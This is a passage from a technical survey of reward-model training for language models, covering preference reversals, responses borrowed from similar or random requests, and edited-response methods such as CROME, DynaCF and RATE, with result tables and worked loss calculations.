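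RPR's content probably explains this. Both responses in each pair are good, and every criterion describes something a reasonable user might want, so the model was never trained on a case in which a bad answer should win. Anyone who wants a reward model to handle requests for deliberately poor text, for example to train a filter, would need to include such cases in the training data.

Results on the nonsense criterion are harder to interpret because its two instructions conflict. A model that rates at random scores 50%, but one that favours the more nonsensical response also follows part of the criterion and would score below 50%. Llama's 28.9% on Preference Bench could be an example. A score well above 50%, such as Prometheus-2's 87.6%, is a clearer failure.

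### When one rule explains every reversal

Mao and colleagues got the opposite result when they swapped winners and losers and added a sentence asking for a response as long or as short as possible. But in their conference slides, they say that a model dominated by the responses generalises poorly partly because a different request could reverse the preference.

They used Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, and SHP, a dataset whose labels come from Reddit users' reactions to replies. They altered half of the data so that the amount of training stayed the same. The table gives percent accuracy on each part of RewardBench, averaged over three runs.

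| Part of RewardBench | Original comparisons only | With length reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 84.9 | 80.7 |
| Chat Hard | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Safety | 42.8 | 40.2 |
| Reasoning | 49.0 | 36.5 |
| Average | 52.0 | 46.4 |

The averages varied by only about one point between runs, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. More than half of it comes from the reasoning part. But the model trained on the original comparisons already scored below the 50% expected from random guessing on three of the four parts. The experiment therefore shows that length reversals made a poor reward model worse, but not how they would affect a good one.

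Too little data is an unlikely explanation. The text of Mao and colleagues' appendix gives no sample counts for the altered set, but *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) puts SHP's training set at about 349,000 comparisons. If Mao and colleagues used the whole training set, half of it would be about 174,000 comparisons, more than eight times the number of RPR comparisons used to fine-tune Mistral RM.

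Replacing some ordinary comparisons with altered ones may have hurt performance, but it probably wasn't the main cause, because Mao and colleagues' own training method reached 51.6% on the same mixture.

A small calculation shows how length, being easy to learn, could turn the model's request-independent preference against the original winners, as Mao and colleagues found. They measure that preference as a kind of average gap over the requests that could go with a pair of responses. With two equally likely requests, it is simply the midpoint of the two gaps. Suppose that the model puts the original winner ahead by 0.5 under the original request, where the reason for the label is subtle. Under the altered request, where length settles the matter, it puts the other response ahead by 3. The midpoint is

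(0.5 − 3) / 2 = −1.25,

which favours the original loser, even though the model gets both comparisons right. The model might then carry some of that preference over to new requests that don't mention length. A complete reversal balances the labels, but it doesn't make the two reasons equally easy to learn.

A crude rule about length, like the one for the recursion pair, solves all of the altered SHP comparisons. The reasons for the reversals in RPR, by contrast, come from 40 categories, and the instructions discouraged criteria about detail or simplicity. Joshi and He's results with single kinds of edits are a reason to think this variety matters.

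The altered labels may also be wrong more often. Suppose someone asks for legal advice and receives a sound explanation and a short, mistaken reply. If the user adds "as short as possible", the construction labels the mistaken reply the winner, even though it still isn't the better answer. RPR avoids this problem by requiring both responses to be good. A length reversal would be more defensible if both replies were correct and the request gave an ordinary reason for brevity, such as needing to text the answer to someone who is driving.

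The two experiments also used different models. Mistral RM was seven times larger and already worked well as a reward model, and 40% of its fine-tuning data consisted of ordinary comparisons. Variety is the most plausible explanation for the different results, but the experiments don't isolate its effect because neither team trained the same model on both kinds of reversal.

### Reversals based on what is known about a user

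A criterion or scenario usually applies to one request, but a description of a user can change the winner in many comparisons. Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write profiles of five invented users and then to choose the winner in each RPR test pair from each user's point of view. When given the profile, Mistral RM matched these choices 70.7% of the time before fine-tuning on reversals and 80.3% afterwards.

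They also had GPT-4 Turbo write profiles from samples of each user's past choices. The fine-tuned model matched 52.8% of choices with no profile, 63.7% with a profile based on two past choices, and 76.2% with one based on 32. For two of the users, accuracy without a profile was only 31% and 37%, so the model usually preferred the response they had rejected.

Using the past choices directly is harder. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models that receive four of a user's earlier comparisons, with the winners marked, before scoring responses to a new request. They swapped some of the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in this history and left the text unchanged. In one data set, one simulated user always prefers the more helpful response and another always prefers the more honest one. Swapping labels can make the first user's history look like the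 second's.

They kept an altered history only if it fitted at least one simulated user and every user it fitted preferred the other response to the new request. The correct answer therefore had to reverse, but only 14.05% of the initially correct predictions changed. This figure is an average across three data sets and two small language models with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters.

The models did make some use of the history. On the data set with two simulated users, adding the history raised the smaller model's accuracy on training examples from 48.4% to 97.1%, but the model scored only 53.3% on new examples. It had apparently used the history to memorise answers, perhaps by recognising earlier questions, without learning about the user from the labels. Because accuracy was so close to chance, many of the predictions that counted as right at first were probably lucky guesses.

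Explicitly telling the model to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help. It raised the share of changed predictions from 6.8% to 9.0% on the data set with two users, but lowered it from 20.8% to 8.2% on a similar data set with four users.

Wang and colleagues then tried a method that uses each past comparison to adjust some of the model's weights, in one direction for the chosen response and in the opposite direction for the rejected one. With this method, 77.81% of the predictions changed. Part of that increase follows from the design, because reversing every past label exactly reverses the adjustment to the score gap. The method's accuracy on new comparisons was between 61% and 75%, so a model can respond strongly to a change in the request and still often choose the wrong response.

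*PairPref* scores its two situations together, so it counts both kinds of failure, whether assistants pick from the four replies or write their own.

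## Can the losing response come from a similar request?

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the criteria, scenarios and responses for the reversals in RPR. Reusing responses from existing data sets takes less work, because nobody has to write or label anything new. These data sets contain many requests with good responses, and a good response to one request is usually a bad response to another. If two requests are similar, the good response to each can serve as the losing response to the other.

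Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, built a benchmark called Contrast Instructions this way, inspired by the contrast sets of language research. In their opening example, one request asks what RAM stands for and the other asks what ROM stands for. Crossing the two answers gives a preference reversal:

| Request | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
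| What does RAM stand for in computing? | Random Access Memory. | Read-Only Memory. |
| What does ROM stand for in computing? | Read-Only Memory. | Random Access Memory. |

In RPR, the losing essay about pineapple was still a reasonable answer to the basic question. Here the losing response is wrong, so the label is easier to defend.

Shen and colleagues drew their pairs from the test portions of four public data sets, which cover questions from the StackExchange websites, translations, news summaries and paraphrases of tweets. They found similar requests with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. The team kept pairs of requests with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.9. The lower limit keeps the requests close in meaning, and the upper limit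 is meant to exclude two wordings of the same request. In one pair they kept, one request asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models and the other asks for those in additive models.

### Two measures of consistency

Call the requests x_A and x_B and their good responses y_A and y_B. Response consistency is the share of pairs in which

r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_A, y_B),

so the request stays fixed and the reward model has to pick the right response. Instruction consistency is the share in which

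r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_B, y_A),

so the response stays fixed and the model has to give it a higher score under its own request.

Splitting the score into c(x), g(y) and h(x, y) shows that the two measures have different weaknesses. The gap behind response consistency is

[g(y_A) − g(y_B)] + [h(x_A, y_A) − h(x_A, y_B)],

so a model's general liking for one response can still decide the result. The gap behind instruction consistency is

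[c(x_A) − c(x_B)] + [h(x_A, y_A) − h(x_B, y_A)].

Here g cancels but c does not, and ordinary training leaves c arbitrary. Suppose a reward model ranks responses correctly under both the RAM and ROM questions, and someone adds 5 to every score it gives under the ROM question. Its rankings under each question stay the same, but "Random Access Memory" may now score higher under the ROM question than under its own. Low instruction consistency is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores requests. Relatedly, Shen and colleagues expected lower scores on this measure because standard training teaches models to rank responses, not requests.

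Adding the response gaps from both directions removes both problems:

[r(x_A, y_A) − r(x_A, y_B)] + [r(x_B, y_B) − r(x_B, y_A)].

Every c and every g appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and only the h terms are left. This crossed difference is positive if the model, on balance, matches the responses to the right requests.

### How reward models and people scored

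Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a separate reward model on each data set, starting from LLaMA, a language model with seven billion parameters. They also trained versions with crossed comparisons from the training portions added to the data. The table shows averages over the four data sets, in percent.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With crossed comparisons added | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 53.6 | 64.2 | 82.8 |
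| Instruction consistency | 49.4 | 62.9 | 81.7 |
| Accuracy on ordinary comparisons | 75.6 | 76.6 | not measured |

The ordinary models picked the right response in about three quarters of ordinary comparisons but in only 53.6% of crossed ones, little better than chance. If that accuracy holds in both directions, the share of reversals where they got both directions right was only about seven percentage points higher than the share where they got both wrong.

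The worst result, 47.7%, came from the news summaries, although these should have been easy. In one published pair, one article is about a woman who lost her home in a storm on Staten Island and the other is about a couple in Devon who had a daughter after fertility treatment, so matching the names would be enough to pick the right summary. *RRM* suggests that such failures happen because both responses in ordinary preference data are about the right topic, so a reward model never has to check the topic and may not learn to.

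The human figures come from the majority vote of three of the researchers on 100 randomly chosen items. People's mistakes may account for some of the missing 17 or 18 points, but some of the labels are also doubtful. In one pair, a tweet calls the American football player EJ Manuel "the 1st QB gone", and another predicts that he will be the first quarterback taken in the 2013 draft. The borrowed loser for the first tweet says that Manuel was the first quarterback selected in that draft, which is a good paraphrase of the tweet and arguably clearer than the winner.

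Training on crossed comparisons raised response consistency by almost 11 points but left it far below the human figure. Shen and colleagues call this gain unfair because the training and test comparisons have the same format. They also tried two methods that use no crossed data. One replaces words in the training responses with synonyms, and the other averages each score with those of similar training examples. Together, the two methods reached only 57.3% and 54.1%.

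Accuracy on ordinary comparisons rose by one point, so a developer who relied on that test would hardly have noticed the difference between the two reward models.

### Effects on the language model

To find out whether the difference matters in use, Shen and colleagues trained two language models by reinforcement learning on StackExchange questions, the first with the ordinary reward model and the second with the reward model trained with crossed comparisons. Human raters compared the two models' answers to 500 new questions. They preferred the second model's answer in 42.2% of cases and the first model's in 31.1%, and were unsure in 26.7%. With about 500 judgments, a lead of this size is unlikely to be due to chance.

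Raters also judged the answers separately. For the first three rows of the table, they gave each answer 0, 50 or 100%. The last two rows show the share of answers that they accepted or rejected.

| Judgment | Ordinary reward model | Trained with crossed comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 92.4 | 92.2 |
| Usefulness | 50.9 | 57.8 |
| Factuality | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| Accepted | 44.0 | 52.0 |
| Rejected | 26.0 | 28.0 |

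Relevance had little room to improve, because both models nearly always stayed on topic. Usefulness improved, as one would hope when the losing responses are on topic but answer a slightly different question. In one example, a user asks whether "Could you please bring me a lemonade?" is correct. The model trained with the ordinary reward model said that "lemonade" can't be used for a single glass, then recommended a sentence containing "a lemonade". The other model explained that the word is usually uncountable but can mean a glass of lemonade. Also unsurprisingly, factuality hardly changed. "Read-Only Memory" loses because it answers another question, so a reward model doesn't learn to detect false statements from the comparison.

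On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, the score rose from 3.44 to 3.89 for single questions and from 2.39 to 3.18 for longer exchanges.

These results don't show that crossing the requests caused the improvement. The better reward model had extra training data, and Shen and colleagues did not compare it with one that received the same number of extra ordinary comparisons. They also used only one of the four data sets to test the effect on language models.

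### Losers from neighbouring and modified requests

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used losing responses borrowed from similar requests to make a test hard. Its benchmark, LLMBar, has 419 comparisons, and 134 of them use these "neighbour instructions". Each neighbour is the most similar request in the same data set that falls below a similarity threshold. A relatively weak language model answered the original request, and a stronger model or a person answered the neighbour. The borrowed response therefore tends to be more polished, even though it answers the wrong request.

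LLMBar's creators then discarded every comparison on which a majority of eight ChatGPT judgments were correct, and checked and corrected the rest by hand. Two researchers who had not built LLMBar agreed 95% of the time on a sample of 60 comparisons from its hard part.

When told only to pick the better response, GPT-4 was right on 64.2% of the neighbour comparisons. It reached 85.4% when Zeng and colleagues gave it rules that put following the request first and had it write its own criteria and a reference answer before judging. Two public reward models scored 17.9% and 38.1%. All three models are from 2023, and current ones are much stronger.

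A score of 17.9% is far below chance, so the reward model must have relied on something that favored the losing response, most likely polish. The filtering made such scores more likely because it kept comparisons that another model had already gotten wrong. But the result also shows that these comparisons are not request-dependent in the strict sense. If the less polished response usually wins, a scorer that sees only the responses can do well by preferring clumsy writing. This matters little in a test, since few models have that preference, but training on such comparisons could teach it to a model.

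Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, used losing responses written for similar requests as training data. They started with 20,582 requests that people had sent to chatbots, most of them involving reasoning. For each one, the language model Mixtral wrote a normal response, which became the winner. It then wrote a modified request, "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original, and a good response to it. This second response became the loser for the original request.

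The team trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct as a judge that writes out its reasoning before choosing a response. For each comparison, they sampled 15 judgments, kept one that picked the intended winner, and discarded the comparison if none did. They fine-tuned the judge on the judgments they kept, used the improved judge to produce new ones, and repeated the process five times. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3% without any human preference labels. Training the same judge on HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human annotations, gave 85.6% after one round and at best 87.0% after several.

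The most relevant experiment changed only the source of the losing response. The judge scored 80.7% on RewardBench when Mixtral wrote a deliberately bad response to the original request, and 83.8% when the losing response was a good response to a modified request. When Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for responses that looked good but were unhelpful, most were either correct or obviously wrong. A good answer to a slightly different question is easier to produce, and its writing may not reveal that it should lose.

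### Losers from random requests

*RRM* takes responses from requests chosen at random. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, shuffled a data set of 700,000 comparisons twice, so that each request had its own two responses and four from unrelated requests. Those six responses form 15 pairs, one of which is the original comparison. In eight others, only one response belongs to the request, and it wins even if it lost the original comparison. In the remaining six, neither belongs, and the label is a tie.

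The shuffling has a useful property. Each response wins against borrowed responses under its own request and loses equally often when other requests borrow it. Suppose request 1 borrows from request 2, request 2 from request 3, and so on, until the last one borrows from request 1. Any shuffle consists of rings like this. If a response-only scorer gives the responses scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, the gaps between winners and losers add up to

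(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + … + (sₙ − s₁) = 0.

The loss log(1 + e^(−gap)) curves upward, so its average can't be lower than its value at the average gap. The average gap is 0, so the average loss is at least log 2. This is the same limit as for a preference reversal, since a two-way swap is the shortest possible ring.

The team ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new comparisons and kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Together with the originals, this left 2.4 million comparisons. The ordinary model was therefore off by that much on roughly a third of the new comparisons it scored, even though the losing responses came from unrelated requests. Some of these errors were on ties, where it gave one of two irrelevant responses a much higher score than the other.

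Filtering can upset the balance between wins and losses. In the original data, the winner was longer than the loser in about 60% of pairs. In the final training set, the lengths were much closer, but the average winner was slightly shorter than the average loser.

The next table compares the RewardBench results with those of *Self-Taught Evaluators*. The reward model in *RRM* started from Gemma-2 with nine billion parameters.

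| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B judge, before training | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 75.4 |
| The same judge after five rounds | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 | 88.3 |
| Gemma-2 reward model, original data | 97.77 | 51.54 | 78.54 | 94.58 | 80.61 |
| Gemma-2 reward model, borrowed responses added | 96.51 | 65.57 | 83.90 | 90.62 | 84.15 |

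Both methods gained most on Chat Hard and Safety. Most of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar, including the comparisons with neighbour instructions, so part of the gain there is on tests built much like the training data. The Safety gains are better evidence of transfer.

*RRM* reports that reasoning accuracy fell by four points, and suggests that this is because mathematics and coding contain fewer misleading cues to remove. The labels may also have contributed, because they rank a wrong solution to the right problem above every response borrowed from another request. This teaches a reward model to value relevance on tasks where correctness matters more.

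The new reward model greatly improved language models' scores on AlpacaEval-2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's, adjusted for length. A model trained with labels from the new reward model scored 52.49%, compared with 33.46% using the ordinary one. In best-of-N selection with 64 candidates, switching from the ordinary reward model to the new one raised the score from 40.52% to 62.82% and shortened the average answer from 2,992 to 1,770 characters.

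Much of this gain may come from removing the preference for length rather than from better use of requests. ODIN, a method that only separates length from quality, reached 48.29% in the same test, which accounts for more than three quarters of the gain. Leaving out the ties still gave 51.73%, so they contributed little. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found that borrowing responses from random requests was effective.

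### When the borrowed response always loses

In *Self-Taught Evaluators* and LLMBar, the borrowed response never wins. This leaves room for a response-only cue. Suppose people write the winners, and a language model that begins every answer with "Great question!" writes the losers:

| Request | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| What does RAM stand for in computing? | Random Access Memory. | Great question! ROM stands for Read-Only Memory. |

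A reward model can get this comparison right by penalising "Great question!", and the same rule works for every other comparison in the set. The rule stops working if the set also includes the opposite comparison, where the user asks about ROM and the response with "Great question!" wins.

Wang and colleagues randomized which response comes first, which prevents a judge from learning that the winner is always in one position but doesn't remove differences in how the two responses are written. They also used one model to write both responses, which helps more. However, that model saw the winner before writing the loser and had instructions to make the loser unsuitable, which could leave traces in the text. Training the same judge without the requests would show how well it can pick the winner from these traces.

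Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, show how badly such a cue can mislead a model. They trained a scorer for image captions on pairs in which a person's caption always beat a language model's caption of the same image. The scorer was right 36% of the time on a standard benchmark, which is below chance. Among several captions, it consistently picked ones that described more things not in the image. It had apparently learned to recognise human writing rather than accuracy.

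*RRM* includes a test of the opposite case, where every response appears both as a winner and as a loser. The team added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the winners in the original data. Ordinary training taught the reward model to favour this phrase. When the team added borrowed responses, the same winners also appeared as losers under other requests, and the resulting model chose responses with the phrase less often.

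Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, build both directions into a single training example. They take a request with several constraints, change some of them to create a second request, and obtain a response to each. The training objective then compares the two correct pairings with the two incorrect ones. In the notation used here, the probability that the correct pairings win is

σ(r(x_A, y_A) + r(x_B, y_B) − r(x_A, y_B) − r(x_B, y_A)).

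The expression in brackets is the crossed difference, so neither c nor g can affect it. Zhang and colleagues use this objective to train a language model without a separate reward model. The objective improved on Direct Preference Optimization, which compares two responses to one request, by 2.18% on their own test and by an average of 2.83% on three others.

However, this objective doesn't discourage a response-only preference. Suppose a model correctly scores y_A higher by 4 under the first request but wrongly scores it higher by 1 under the second. The crossed difference is 4 − 1 = 3, so the loss is only about 0.05. Treating the two as separate comparisons gives a loss of about 1.33, most of it from the mistake. Separate comparisons are safer for a reward model that has to rank responses correctly under each request.

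Crossing also needs a good response to each request. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) criticises IOPO for this, because perfect responses to requests with many constraints are hard to obtain. The paper's method takes whatever response a model produces and reverses the constraints it fails to meet, so that the response fits the new request without having to be improved. For example, if the original request prohibits lists and the response contains one, the new request asks for a list.

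### How similar should the two requests be?

If the requests are far apart, a reward model needs only to match topics:

| Request | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| What does RAM stand for in computing? | Random Access Memory. | Pack socks, sunscreen and your passport. |

The winner of this comparison depends on the request, since the packing advice would win under a different one. But a model can pick the winner by recognising computing terms, without using the meaning of "RAM", and learning to do that would not help it with the ROM comparison.

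When Li and colleagues took every losing caption from another image, their scorer reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on the benchmark than the same model without that training. They think the scorer learned a shortcut based on length and style. Losing captions that changed one fact in the correct caption, such as the colour of a fence, worked much better.

They also give a theoretical reason why unrelated losers teach so little. If losers are drawn independently of the request, the ideal score is, up to a constant and a scale factor,

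log [p(y | x) / p(y)],

where p(y | x) is the probability of the response given this request, and p(y) is its probability over all requests. The ratio is high for responses that are much more common under this request than elsewhere, which mainly reflects topic. Suppose a certain kind of careless mistake halves a response's probability under every request. It then halves both p(y | x) and p(y), and the ratio doesn't change. A scorer trained only on such comparisons has no reason to mark the mistake down.

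*RRM* nevertheless improved its reward model with losing responses taken from unrelated requests. It kept all the original comparisons, which can still teach general quality, and dropped new ones that were already easy for the model. Shen and colleagues' results on news summaries also suggest that some reward models have not even learned to match a response to the topic of the request. Unrelated losing responses can teach this, but they add little once a model has learned it.

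*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) trains models that judge each step of a solution. It treats steps from other problems as too easy to reject, so it uses a later step from the same solution as the loser. That step may be correct in itself, but it has been placed too early, so the model has to check whether it follows from what has been written so far. This method turned about 26,000 pairs into roughly 220,000 without further human labels.

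Requests can also be too similar. Zeng and colleagues warn that the borrowed response may then correctly answer the original request, as happened with the tweets about EJ Manuel. A similarity score can't reliably prevent this. The questions about RAM and ROM differ by one letter but need different answers, while two questions with few words in common may need the same answer. The limits of 0.75 and 0.9 apply only to the embedding model that Shen and colleagues used, since another model would score the same requests differently.

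Two requests may lead to responses that differ in a way a reward model should not learn. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) examines pairs of requests that differ only in the race or gender they mention. The researchers sampled responses to both versions and scored every response under both with Skywork-Reward-V2. On average, a response scored higher under the version it was written for, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. They calculated each gap as half the difference between the two groups of responses, which is half the crossed difference, so neither c nor g can explain it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.15 means a preference of about 54% to 46%. The preference is small, but reinforcement learning would reward a language model for tailoring its answers to race or gender. Crossing such requests in training data would strengthen this preference.

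Similarity is therefore useful for finding candidate pairs, but someone still has to check whether the borrowed response would satisfy the request for which it is supposed to lose. Zeng and colleagues checked all of LLMBar by hand. Contrast Instructions relied on the similarity limits instead, and its human score of about 83% suggests that a noticeable share of its labels would have failed this check.

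## Is it enough to edit the responses?

Borrowing a response adds a new losing response to a comparison without any new writing. Most researchers who build counterfactual data for reward models instead keep the request and edit one of its responses. The original and edited versions differ in one known respect, so the researchers know which should win.

Suppose a user asks when people first landed on the Moon. One response says that Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, and an editor changes the year to 1979. The original wins, and a reward model can learn from the pair to check dates. But it learns nothing about reading requests. The edited statement is false whatever the user asked, so g, the part of the score that ignores the request, can separate the two versions on its own. An edit that adds flattery or repeats a paragraph usually has the same weakness. Kaushik and colleagues found a similar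 limit in natural language inference, where training on edited hypotheses hardly improved a classifier's performance on edited premises.

### Improving or spoiling one quality at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called CROME. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that should matter in an answer to each request, such as accuracy or conciseness. It then rewrites the winning response to be worse on one of these qualities, or the losing response to be better on one. CROME pairs each rewrite with its original and labels the version that is better on that quality as the winner.

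In one example, the user asks for a table of two causes of global warming. The accuracy edit expands the losing response, for instance by explaining that darker land surfaces absorb more radiation. The conciseness edit shortens the same response. Both edited versions beat the original, so always choosing the longer response would get the conciseness comparison wrong.

The request influences which edits the language model makes, but a reward model may be able to pick the better version without it. CROME therefore also places pairs of responses under unrelated requests and labels each pair a tie. For example, it puts two answers about the themes of John Fletcher's comedy *The Chances* under a question about two standards for connecting electronic devices. *RRM* uses similar ties. From all the new comparisons, Srivastava and colleagues kept those that an ordinary reward model ranked incorrectly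 or with low confidence.

The loss on a tie is the average of the losses for the two possible winners. For a response-only scorer, this is half the total loss on a preference reversal, so it is also smallest when the gap d is 0. But the same two responses also appear under their own request, where one of them wins. If each such comparison comes with one tie, a response-only scorer does best at d = log 3, about 1.10, where it gives the winner a 75% chance of being preferred and its total loss is about 1.12. A model that uses the request can approach a total loss of 0.69, the lowest possible loss on the tie alone.

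Using the request therefore lowers the loss by 0.43 for a tie, compared with 1.39 for a reversal. The response-only scorer still ranks the original comparison correctly, because the tie weakens its preference but doesn't reverse it. A reward model can get the whole benefit by using the request only to check whether the responses are on topic. If they are, it can judge them as it would without the request.

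Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, starting from the nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent for Bradley–Terry models, including one trained with the method from *RRM*.

| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 97.26 | 58.85 | 69.30 | 91.17 | 79.14 |
| RRM | 97.21 | 69.15 | 73.13 | 94.35 | 83.46 |
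| CROME | 96.28 | 65.83 | 84.05 | 95.70 | 85.46 |

CROME's advantage over RRM comes mostly from Safety. The advantage is less consistent on Chat Hard, which includes LLMBar's comparisons with neighbouring requests. Srivastava and colleagues tried three base models and two kinds of reward model, and RRM scored higher on Chat Hard in three of the six combinations.

RewardBench 2, a later benchmark, separates the two abilities better. On factuality, CROME scored 65.26%, against 58.74% for ordinary training and 55.79% for RRM. On precise instruction following, where the request sets the requirement, CROME scored 31.87%, against 33.75% for ordinary training and 37.50% for RRM. The two-point drop from ordinary training could be due to chance, but the results show no gain.

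CROME did reduce reliance on superficial features. For reward models that read both responses together and pick one, it raised accuracy from 63.54% to 83.24% on 761 RewardBench comparisons where the correct response was at least 100 tokens (word pieces) shorter. On reWordBench, which alters the wording or format of test items without changing their meaning, accuracy rose from 59.97% to 73.07%. When the same models each chose from 32 candidates, GPT-4 judged CROME's choice better in 44.79% of cases and the ordinary model's better in 21.88%.

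The ties contributed to these gains, since a version without them did worse on RewardBench. Srivastava and colleagues also made ties by paraphrasing a response or by rewriting the loser to match the winner's content. They point out that such a rewrite can accidentally change the response's quality, which makes the tie label wrong. Placing existing responses under an unrelated request avoids that risk.

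### Adding a known fault to the losing response

CROME doesn't need a list of shortcuts, but Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) started with one in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. Their list was length, structure (such as bulleted lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they collected 100 requests and had GPT-4o answer them. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to add the feature, and rewrote that version to remove it. Three people compared the two rewrites, and their majority vote served as the standard.

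Four reward models trained on Skywork data chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs.

To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to add the feature to the losing response in training comparisons where neither response had it, leaving the winner unchanged. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such comparisons per feature, with some extra conversations for structure and jargon. The table shows the change in percentage points.

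| Feature | Preference for the version with the feature | Disagreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are large enough to rule out chance. On structure, the reward models had already chosen lists about as often as people did, so training them on comparisons where the list loses made them choose lists less often than people do.

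These comparisons reward a rule that depends only on the responses, such as "the response with jargon loses". That rule suits a beginner's question about exercise, but a physiologist might want the technical terms. Lists raise the same problem. When Bharadwaj and colleagues label structure, their prompt records whether the user asked for a list, but the selection rule they describe depends only on the responses. Suppose a user asked for a list and neither response provided one. Adding a list to the losing response fixes its main fault, but the new comparison still labels it the loser.

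### Using edits to find unreliable comparisons

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edited responses to decide how much each original comparison should count, rather than as training examples. A program edits the winning response by fixed rules that remove headings, bullets and numbering, cut repetition, or replace confident phrases with neutral ones. The rules for mathematics and code are more cautious and must preserve every number.

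During training, the reward model scores the winner and its edited versions. The method measures how much the winner's lead changes on average, and adds a penalty when an edited version falls behind the loser. If the result is s, the comparison gets the weight

max(0.1, 1 − s).

Suppose the winner leads by 1.2, and its lead falls to 0.7 after the program strips its headings. If this is the only edit, s is 0.5 and the comparison counts half as much as usual.

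Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 on HelpSteer3. The next table gives accuracy in percent. In the hard part of RM-Bench, the losing response has the more attractive length or formatting.

| Test | Qwen3-4B, ordinary | Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | Qwen3-8B, ordinary | Qwen3-8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard part | 41.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 69.0 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
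| RewardBench | 83.2 | 85.5 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 67.9 | 68.0 |

The largest gains came on the hard part of RM-Bench, where shortcuts are most misleading. The extra scoring slowed training by about a tenth. Computing the weights only once, before training, lowered the smaller model's RM-Bench score to 66.4%, which is below its score with ordinary training.

The rules can break a requirement that appears only in the request. Suppose a user wants to descale a kettle and asks for numbered steps to tick off. The winning response has numbered steps, and the losing one is a paragraph. When the program removes the numbering and line breaks, nearly all the words remain, so the edit passes a check that compares it only with the original response. But the edited response no longer has the numbered steps the user asked for.

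A reward model that takes the request into account should now lower the winner's score sharply. DynaCF would treat that drop as reliance on a shortcut and could cut the comparison's weight to 0.1. The method may therefore give less weight to some of the comparisons that teach a reward model to use the request. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may occasionally remove useful information. They report only overall and safety scores for RewardBench and RewardBench 2, so the effect on instruction following is unknown.

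They also tried training on the edited pairs directly, with the edited winner still labelled the winner. The smaller model's average over the three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 73.8% at the higher of two settings. Wrong labels like the one in the kettle example may have contributed, but the experiment doesn't separate them from other causes.

### Rewriting twice

Even a correct edit may change more than the editor intended. For example, GPT-4o usually fixes typing errors when asked to change something else. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* how this misleads anyone who uses rewrites to measure a reward model's preferences. They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review began with a vowel. A reward model scored one review as follows.

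| Version | Opening words | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great" | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see" | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great" | No | −5.6 |

Typing errors lower the score by two points, but comparing the original with the first rewrite makes the opening vowel look responsible. Comparing the two rewrites gives a difference of zero because GPT-4o corrected the typing errors in both. Over many reviews, the single-rewrite estimate grew worse as the researchers added more errors, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

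The correction works only on average and under certain conditions. Reber and colleagues prove that it gives the right answer if the side effects of rewriting don't depend on the direction of the edit, and if their effect on the score adds to that of the feature. Length could violate the first condition, because a model asked to lengthen an answer may invent details, and a model asked to shorten it again may cut them.

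Reber and colleagues tested leading reward models and found a much larger apparent preference for length when they simply compared long and short responses than when they used RATE. Much of that apparent preference came from other differences between the responses.

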